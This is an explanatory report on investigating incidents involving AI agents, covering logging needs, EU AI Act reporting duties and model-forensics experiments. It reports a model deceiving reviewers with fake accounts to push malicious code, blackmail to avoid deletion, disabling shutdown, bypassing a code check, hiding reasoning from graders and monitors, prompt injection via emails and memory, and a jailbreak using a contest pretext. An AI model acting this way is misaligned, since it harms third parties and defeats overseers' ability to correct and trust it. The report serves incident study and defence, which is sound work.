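| System prompt | Whether standing instructions encouraged the act or left out something the agent needed |
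| User's prompts | Whether the task was vague or conflicted with other instructions |
| Tool results and other outside text | Whether the agent received false, incomplete or malicious information |
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote about its inputs, assumptions and next steps |
| Model outputs | Which actions the model requested, and in what order |
| Scaffold code and logs | Whether software altered, dropped or failed to filter something |
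| Tool permissions and documentation | What the agent could reach, and whether it had adequate instructions |
| Change logs | Whether the behaviour began with an update |

In their version of this matching, Ezell and colleagues treat user prompts and tool results as evidence only about context, and scaffold logs as evidence only about the system. To identify cognitive errors, they rely on the chain of thought, the model's outputs, and details such as timestamps. This is too narrow, because a misreading is a mismatch between a request and an act, so an investigator needs the request as well. The investigator also needs the scaffold's log to check whether the scaffold passed on a warning, since an agent can't overlook a warning it never received. The chain of thought is the most direct of these records, but models do not always write down the reasoning that produced an act.

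Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues divide it between the incident report and a fuller file that developers and deployers keep for investigators.

| Material | In the incident report | Kept for investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs for every component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
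| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation details, change logs; for severe cases, scaffold code and access to the model |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it can do and what access it requires | Every attempted call and response, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

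Fuller records only help if they still exist when someone notices the harm. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules. For some approved customers, the company agreed to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that developers extend when an investigation needs it, with a longer period from the start for agents that handle purchases, financial decisions or weapon-related content.

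Some evidence never reaches the developer, such as which accounts the user connected and which libraries they had installed. Developers could ask users to volunteer this information after an incident. A log of browser snapshots may also fail to show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### Memory, delegation and identity

Pustozerova and colleagues used their consultation with 23 experts to draw up a longer list. It is meant for security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent, though they expect the description of the agent to be useful for other incidents too. They want investigators to have:

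- the full context, meaning all the text available to the model at each step, along with its messages, its reasoning and the source and version of outside data
- everything the agent read from or wrote to memory
- its intended and effective autonomy
- the tools it could have used, and the tools it did use, with the arguments it passed and the responses it received
- its actions on the operating system
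- the identity and credentials it acted under, the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, and the trust boundaries between components
- for systems of several agents, the planned architecture, the agents that took part, their messages and the protocols they used

Several items cover both what the design allowed and what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues compare tools to Android app permissions; apps often request more than they use. Comparing what was allowed with what happened also helps show how much an agent decided. Emailing a file is much stronger evidence of a choice when the agent could have asked its user a question instead than when it had no way to ask.

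An agent may keep notes in memory from one session to the next, and an attacker can plant an instruction in those notes weeks before the harm. The log of the harmful run then contains only the agent reading its own note, so the instruction appears to have come from the agent itself. Investigators could correct this mistake with a record of when the note entered memory and where it came from.

Delegation creates a similar problem. An agent that sends a harmful message may be faithfully carrying out a request from another agent that received bad data. The first agent may be acting with a user's permissions or through its own account, and investigators need to know which to tell whether it bypassed an access control. Sometimes every component works as intended and the harm arises from how they interact, so a log of any single component will look normal.

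Nobody has yet worked out how to collect all these records efficiently, or how much time before and after an incident the logs need to cover. Storing credentials in the logs is risky because a file of working passwords is a target for attackers. Recording an identifier for each credential instead would usually be enough to establish which one the agent used.

### A leaked email

In 2025 security researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues identified three likely factors: a scaffold that failed to filter the input or the output, a malicious email in the inbox, and an error by the model. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions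 for the user's or had recognised that they were not the user's and followed them anyway.

In a made-up case, a manager tells her email agent, "Get the payroll file checked before Friday," and the agent sends the file to a stranger outside the company. There are at least four possible explanations, and fuller records would settle which is correct.

| Explanation | What happened | What the records would contain |
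|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An email in the inbox had hidden text telling assistants to send payroll files to the stranger | The instruction and the address, in a tool result that the model received before it sent the file |
| Misread request | An earlier email mentioned that Dana checks payroll, and the agent picked the wrong Dana | Both Danas in the contacts result, and no text directing the file to the stranger |
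| Scaffold fault | The model gave the right address and the software substituted another | One address in the model's raw output and a different one in the call the mail server received |
| Agent's own step | The agent searched the web for a bookkeeper and sent the file to the first one it found | A search that the model requested, then the send, with no instruction from anyone to use an outsider |

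The order of the checks matters. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened by step $t$, $c_t$ the context that the scaffold builds from it, $y_t$ the model's output, and $a_t$ the action that software carries out:

$$h_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{scaffold}}\; c_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{model}}\; y_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{scaffold}}\; a_t$$

An investigator can first compare $y_t$ with $a_t$. If the addresses differ, the software changed the recipient after the model had finished. The investigator can then compare $h_t$ with $c_t$. Suppose the contacts tool returned both Danas, but the scaffold cut the list to one to save space. The agent would appear to have picked the wrong person, even though it never saw the right one. The error comes from the model's step only if neither comparison reveals a problem. In that case, the contents of $c_t$ help to distinguish between the other three explanations.

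A prompt injection leaves evidence in the agent's context. If the stranger's address appears only in the hidden text, it is hard to explain the email any other way. It is harder to show that the agent chose the step itself, because investigators must rule out any instruction in the context. A single missing web page or memory entry could have contained one. Gaps in the records therefore tend to make an agent look more autonomous than it was.

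A misread request can also be hard to distinguish from a step the agent chose itself. The manager did not say who should check the file, so she left that decision to the agent, intentionally or not. A chain of thought such as "no reviewer named, so I will find one" would suggest that the agent chose to involve a reviewer, while "Dana is the outside accountant" would suggest that it made a mistake. The permission settings show who let the agent email outsiders without approval, but they do not help distinguish between the four explanations.

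### Why a second run may differ

The obvious test is to give the agent the same request again, but a different result proves little. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a small difference early in a run changes what the agent sees later. Suppose that each of 40 steps has a 95% chance of matching the original, provided that all the earlier ones matched. The chance that the whole run matches is

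$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

By the time investigators try to reconstruct an incident, an inbox may also have new messages, a web page may be gone, the agent's memory may have grown, or the developer may have updated the model. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the exact model version, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For serious incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same model and runtime environment, at the developer's premises if necessary.

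If the context was saved, an investigator can replay just the harmful step many times, but may still miss a rare act. If the model sends a confidential file with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ replays shows it is $(1-p)^n$, or about 36% for $p = 0.02$ and 50 replays. Replays are more informative when the investigator compares runs with and without a suspected cause. If the model sends the file in 30 of 100 replays with a suspicious email in the context and in none of 100 without it, the email very probably affected the model's decision.

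All of this depends on having the context itself, which an ordinary transcript may not contain. A transcript often shows only what appeared on the user's screen, so it can omit hidden text in an email that the model received. The scaffold may have shortened earlier messages, and the agent may since have overwritten its notes. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly, so they want the full context stored in a tamper-resistant form.

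Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. It may record where an agent clicked on a web page but not that the button there was labelled "approve". If several components run in parallel and their clocks disagree, the log may put a malicious email after the message it caused. An agent can also alter its own logs if an attacker has programmed or compromised it to do so, so the safest log is one the agent has no permission to change. An attacker who knows what reports contain can also design an attack that leaves no trace in them.

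### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. According to Pustozerova and colleagues' summary of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), high-risk systems must keep logs throughout their lifetime, and companies must retain the logs for at least six months. A system counts as high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III or is part of certain regulated products covered by Annex I.

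These logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, and shows the rest as still in development.

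Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, roughly their developers, to report serious incidents to national authorities. If the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead. The Omnibus kept Article 73's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed other rules, including those that define "high-risk". As a result, the reporting duty may bind few companies before December 2027, even though it is formally in force. The Omnibus also says that the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, this exempts most high-risk systems now in use from Article 73 as well.

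A separate duty matters more for today's agents because it applies to the model, however the agent is used. Article 55(1)(c) covers the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents, as quoted in the law firm act legal's summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's chapter on these models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, based on its code of practice for such models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

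The law does not specify most of what an investigator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the logging articles name no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. The duty to report under Article 73 depends on harm, so if an attacker hijacks an agent but a mail filter stops it, the provider need not report the incident, although the records would be just as instructive. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73, but what counts as a reportable incident remains contested. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that similar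 incidents in future may not be.

The AI Office can order a company to explain a system that the Office supervises, give access to it and retain relevant data. Such an order can preserve only the logs that the company has not already deleted.

### Privacy and secrecy

Full logs conflict with data protection. To investigate the leaked payroll file, someone has to keep a copy of everybody's salary, while EU privacy law tells companies to collect no more personal data than they need. The Omnibus confirms that this law still applies. Ezell and colleagues propose redacting the report and keeping the complete log for a limited time. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and for courts. Public reports would replace the narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain several incidents, so that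 nobody could identify the people involved. However, broad categories would hide unusual incidents, which may be the ones most worth studying when a technology is new.

Companies also want to protect their system prompts, scaffold code and training methods. Investigators could examine these at the developer's premises without taking copies away. In AI Office proceedings, a company under investigation can see the case file under negotiated terms that protect other parties' business secrets, though the Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could attack a competitor's agent to force a report that reveals the competitor's secrets. Publishing only totals would help, but an attacker could file many false reports and work out the competitor's details from the change in the totals.

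Fear of liability is another reason to record little. Ezell and colleagues note that unclear law makes companies wary of documenting incidents. According to act legal, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where some events must be reported, investigators remove names, and the rules protect people who file reports from punishment. Aviation is only a partial comparison, because a pilot who reports a slip mainly risks discipline, which an employer or regulator can agree to waive. An AI company that reports a harmful act by its agent may owe compensation to the people harmed, even if a regulator promises not to punish it.

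Outsiders cannot check a confidential investigation, and Ezell and colleagues warn that the regulators allowed to see the full records may lack the technical expertise to analyse them. They propose making some of the incident data public and publishing regular reports on trends, so that people outside the investigation can at least see what kinds of failure recur.

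## Telling a deliberate plan from a mistake

An investigator can establish from a complete log that an agent chose a harmful step and still not know why. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent deletes ten years of photographs. It may have mistaken them for duplicates, or it may have recognised them and deleted them because they took up the most space. The commands could be identical either way. Investigating why a model did something harmful is called model forensics. The answer affects the remedy, because blocking risky commands may stop a confused agent but not one that looks for a way around the block.

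### Plans built on a misunderstanding

A harmful act can be an error even when an agent chose every step towards it, because a misreading at one step of a reasoning loop can shape all the steps that follow. For example, an agent that mistakes photographs for duplicates might list them, delete them in batches and then check that the space is free. The agent planned and adapted, but it deleted the photographs because of a mistake.

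Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, draw the line between a mistake and a deliberate plan at planning. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer's ordinary programs on a user's behalf. They define a "general mistake" as a slip by an agent that understood the request, such as clicking Delete when it meant to click Save, and contrast it with coordinated effort towards a harmful result that the user did not want. In their main example, a user asks for an account with limited privileges. The agent wrongly concludes that this requires changing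 the remote-login settings for the whole system, and it turns on password login for everyone, which makes the system easier to attack.

Jones and colleagues do not count that agent's act as a general mistake, because it changed the settings deliberately. By the essay's test the act was a mistake, because the agent did not know that the user would object. The two rules depend on different facts about the agent, so the result under one does not determine the result under the other.

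| | The agent knew the user would object | The agent did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **It planned the harmful act** | It notes that the photographs are the only copies, then works out how to delete them | It takes the photographs for duplicates and deletes them folder by folder |
| **It did not plan the act** | It runs a forbidden command as soon as another one fails | It mistypes the name of a folder |

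A finding that an agent acted "deliberately" could refer to the whole top row or only to its left-hand cell. Jones and colleagues leave out general mistakes because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. But a more capable model might also have understood the login request, so their boundary does not cleanly separate safety problems from skill problems.

### Harm from harmless requests

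Jones and colleagues built AutoElicit, a system that searches for harmful behaviour without using malicious requests or prompt injections. It starts from tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer work. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and rewords the request slightly to make that harm more likely. The agent attempts the reworded task, an automated evaluator judges the run, and the system revises the wording and tries again. Every version of the request has to be realistic and harmless.

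The researchers began with 361 reworded requests. The system drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in up to 72.5% of the operating-system cases and 60.8% of the cases involving several applications. People then verified 117 of the successful rewordings and 132 harmful runs. Many of the verified rewordings also drew harmful behaviour from other agents.

These percentages make it hard to assume that a harmful run must have involved an attacker or a malicious user. They do not estimate how often an agent harms someone in ordinary use, because the system kept rewriting each request in search of a failure. To separate deliberate harm from mistakes, Jones and colleagues look for harmful planning in the agent's written reasoning, which they call an imperfect proxy.

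### Signs of a plan

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 were off. Across 122 runs with several models, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs.

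XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts the most serious run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, submitted a malicious change, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 carried on. It described the problems a reviewer had found as an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the attack ended only when the run reached its token limit. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

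The clearest sign of a plan is a harmful step that the agent wrote down before taking it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes a redacted and edited version of Mythos 5's summary of its progress. The summary contained a ranked list of next steps, with the malicious change as a fallback if an earlier attempt to trick the maintainer got no response, so the model had the idea before it acted.

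A ranked list is also evidence that the model weighed alternatives. The evidence is stronger if one of the alternatives was harmless, because an agent that never thought of a harmless route may not have known there was one. Mythos 5 knew of some permitted routes because it had tried them first, but they had failed.

Repeated attempts after a refusal are harder to interpret. An agent that issues the same command forty times may only be stuck in the kind of repetition that Yao and colleagues observed. But an agent that changes its method after each setback is pursuing the same goal, as Mythos 5 did when it answered the warning with a cover story and then tried to put the code back.

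The last sign, knowledge that the step was forbidden, is the hardest to establish. A cover story suggests that the agent expected someone to object. But deceiving an imaginary reviewer could be a legitimate move in a simulated exercise, and Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas". It remarked in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, yet it still treated the developers as part of the test. In a passage that Willison quotes, the institute said in August that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. The log left no serious doubt that Mythos 5 had planned the attack, but it didn't establish what the model knew about the victim, so the institute ran experiments to find out.

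### Changing one feature and running it again

The experiments in model forensics follow a simple sequence. An investigator reads the trajectory and writes down rival explanations for the harmful act. The next step is to find a feature of the situation that would matter under one explanation and not under another. The investigator changes that feature, leaves everything else alone, runs the model many times and compares the rates. If $c$ is the original context and $c'$ is the altered one, the quantity of interest is

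$$\Delta = P(\text{harmful act} \mid c') - P(\text{harmful act} \mid c)$$

and each explanation makes a prediction about $\Delta$. If the disk-cleaning agent took the photographs for duplicates, a note in the context that they are the only copies should cut the rate of deletion sharply. If it did not care, the note should make little difference.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. Researchers found several of these explanations by making a single change to the prompt. In an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. It did so in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. In another experiment, models solving maths problems disabled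 a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority over the problems.

These results differ in how well they support an innocent explanation. The shutdown case looks like a conflict between two instructions, because the behaviour disappeared when the conflict did. In the blackmail case, the wording of the prompt accounts for most of the behaviour, but blackmail in 18% of runs still needs an explanation. An innocent explanation is more doubtful in a third case, where Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to improve a prompt that another model would use to solve maths problems. It often cheated by putting the answers to the practice problems in the prompt. It stopped when the scaffold made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this, and the essay concludes that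 the cause was poor judgement. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if the question made it expect a check.

The essay's most detailed example is an ordinary programming job given to the same model, Kimi. Kimi had to set up an automatic check for a certain kind of error in a code library, then commit a small file (add it to the project's official record). The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after writing that the fixes would be a lot of work.

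The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort. If it was, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and its use of the workaround did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

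The researchers then looked for adversarial misalignment, in which the model knows that the developer would disapprove and goes ahead anyway. They let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, predicting that a model with something to hide would choose to show less more often after cheating, but Kimi did not. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They noted that this conclusion could be wrong because Kimi might have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up.

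The second test measures concealment, which is narrower than knowledge, because a person can knowingly take a shortcut without trying to hide it. Kimi's third-person answers already suggest that it could tell what the developer wanted, so by the essay's definition the workaround may be closer to misalignment than to a mistake, though the misalignment would be trivial.

### Replaying the UK test

Järviniemi and colleagues applied the same approach to Mythos 5. During a long task, the scaffold periodically has the model summarise its work so that it can continue when the full record gets too long. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that one of the developers' accounts was older than the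 exercise, and that the developers were not authorised targets.

The researchers resumed the task 25 times at each of nine settings, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's tool calls, so no run could reach a real person. They counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. They also asked the model directly, starting from the same summaries, whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

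Mythos 5's answers improved as more clarifications were added. After about four, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the attack rate did not change. Even with all 16, the model attacked in every run, although it would usually give the correct answer if asked.

The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack the developers and to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find this concerning, but the ban also reduced the attacks, since a drop from 25 to 3 is much too large to be luck. With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could plausibly lie between about 4% and 30%.

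If a sincere belief that the maintainer was simulated had driven the attack, evidence against that belief should have reduced it. The evidence had no measurable effect on the attacks, while an explicit ban had a large one. This suggests that Mythos 5 gave far more weight to the ban than to the prospect of harming someone. A milder reading is possible because the edited summary still listed the malicious change among the next steps, and a model that mostly follows its own to-do list would behave similarly until something in the summary cancelled that step. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that limits on scope would normally come from the system prompt or the user, and a model may treat those as more binding than a line in its own notes.

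### Reasoning that favours the task

When asked directly, Mythos 5 also gave its reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common one, Mythos 5 noted that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, but many human programmers keep such a file. Other justifications were circular, such as the argument that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one.

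Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence ought to err in both directions.

The timing supports the same conclusion, because Mythos 5 became surer that the maintainer was simulated while the evidence mostly went against it. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. The further the attack had progressed, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers then had another model, Claude Opus 5, assess whether the tool results in each run supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. The results were evidence against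 a link in 18 runs, neutral in 6, and evidence for a link in only 1.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's approach to its task is acceptable. It is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. The model did not plainly know that it was attacking a real person, since it kept writing that it wasn't, but its error was not innocent either, since new facts did not correct it. An investigator who has to pick one label will lose the most useful part of the finding, which is that the model's conclusions about its situation depended on what would let it finish the task.

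Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios in which the models had not already begun an attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle. Opus 5 mostly held back because the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A low attack rate is therefore less reassuring if the model held back only because it could not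 find a way to carry out the attack.

A replay's starting point also matters. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two October assessments, models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. The institute's replay started with the attack already under way, so it is a better guide to whether Mythos 5 would have stopped the attack than to whether it would have started one.

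Anthropic's assessment, published the same day, is just as severe about the conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, but thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first. Bot Mutiny also quotes the institute's admission that its design choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Those choices explain how the model could reach a stranger on the internet, but not why it kept going after the warning.

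### When the chain of thought is incomplete or misleading

Much of this evidence is text the model wrote about itself, and a model's chain of thought may omit or misstate what produced its actions. For example, Macar et al. found that in the blackmail experiments, sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it went on to blackmail, so an investigator who took those sentences as the motive would probably have been wrong. Jones et al. cite 2025 studies by Arcuschin et al., Chen et al. and Lindsey et al. on whether written reasoning matches the model's real reasoning, and a 2025 study by Baker et al. on the risk that models disguise their reasoning.

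IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model reasoned internally during training about how to hide its actions from the grader, but left that reasoning out of its written notes.

A misleading chain of thought also caused Anthropic to misjudge real incidents. In three cases, Claude models attacked outside systems during tests. In July 2026 the company described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and acknowledged that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own account of them. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning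 led them to treat the environment as simulated.

The main reply to this objection is that investigators can test how a model behaves when conditions change, without relying on its account of itself. Anthropic edited transcripts of its own incidents and reran the models from chosen points. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had also attacked a company that it recognised as real but assumed was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The comparison distinguishes a model that had assumed it had permission without checking from one whose actions depended little on the facts.

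Anthropic also tested the model's reasoning by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, without the surrounding task. The copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, so something about the task had probably skewed its reading.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Investigators need to know which feature to change, and they usually get the idea from the chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues, crediting mainly Rohin Shah, that even a chain of thought that let a monitor answer every yes-or-no question correctly would not be enough, because someone still has to think of the right questions. If future models reason without readable text, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

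Replays have a weakness, since a model may behave differently if it suspects that the situation is artificial. In 89% of runs in the institute's broader evaluation, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment. The institute therefore does not confidently attribute the lower attack rates of newer Anthropic models to better training, while Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. This disagreement about the newer models does little to weaken the findings about Mythos 5, which considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs in the broader evaluation.

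### Speaking of motives in software

Words such as "motive", "laziness" and "knew" come from human psychology, and a language model may have nothing that corresponds to them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes this objection seriously and credits most of its discussion to the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. If one part of a model drives an action while another represents a negative judgement of it, it may make no sense to ask what the model as a whole wanted.

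The essay defines a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On this definition, "Kimi is lazy" means that the amount of work a task involves predicts how often the model cuts corners, and anyone can test this by changing the amount of work. The statement makes no claim about feelings. The definition also sets a useful minimum standard, because a label that fits one run but predicts nothing about the next does not identify a motivation.

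"Knew" is harder to redefine in this way, and the essay's distinction between misalignment and mistake depends on it. Mythos 5 gave one answer about harm when asked but acted as though the opposite were true. In a person, one might call this hypocrisy or self-deception, but both words imply a single mind that holds the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation, that alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. An investigator can avoid the problem by leaving "knew" out of the finding and reporting how often the model said the act was harmful and how often it committed the act.

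### METR's proposal

Researchers can use replays to identify the conditions under which a model causes harm, but not how it came to behave that way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, proposed in 2026 that companies investigate both. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against the intentions of their users or developers. They would investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

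Part of each investigation would establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour. Investigators would ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether several copies of a model colluded. Investigators could not determine what the agent would have done in other circumstances from even a complete log, because those events did not happen.

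METR also wants investigators to look for the cause of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs rewarded it, and to judge whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause reliably. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain the model without parts of the training data to see what changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

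The UK institute's investigation shows why this access matters. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them complete tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training. They have since agreed to share transcripts with METR for an independent review.

However, access to a model and its training data does not guarantee an explanation for its behaviour. Anthropic examined its own models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to that stage reduced the bias on a separate test.

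## Judging autonomy in cyberattacks carried out with AI

When criminals or spies use an AI system to attack a network, they choose the goal, so investigators mainly need to find out how much the model decided about how to achieve it. They can place an attack on a range by asking who decided what to do after each result. At one end, a person asks a model for advice and carries out the attack by hand. In the middle, malware sends a model requests that the malware's author wrote in advance, then runs whatever the model returns. At the other end, an AI agent chooses each step within limits that the attacker set.

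Where the evidence is found depends on how the attacker used the AI. If the model gave advice, the conversation is on the servers of the company that runs it. If malware calls a model, its requests are in its code, and anyone who captures a copy can read them. An agent's choices are recorded in its trajectory, which the attacker and the model's provider may have but the victim almost never does.

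### People who ask a model for advice

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Google's model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but when the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, it gave information that could help with a real attack. The hacker chose the target, came up with the cover story and had to use the information.

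Attackers' conversations with an AI system can reveal useful details about their operations. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, and Google used these details to disrupt the group's campaign.

Much of the malicious use on record is still preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Yet 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an attacker's use of an agent is little evidence of what the agent decided during the attack. The sample covers one company's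 models and only those accounts with enough detail to classify.

### Malware that queries a model

In June 2025 Google identified malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, that the Russian government-backed hacking group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator while it sent an open model separate requests for commands to collect information about the computer and to copy documents from certain folders. It ran the commands it received "blindly", in Google's word, and sent the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

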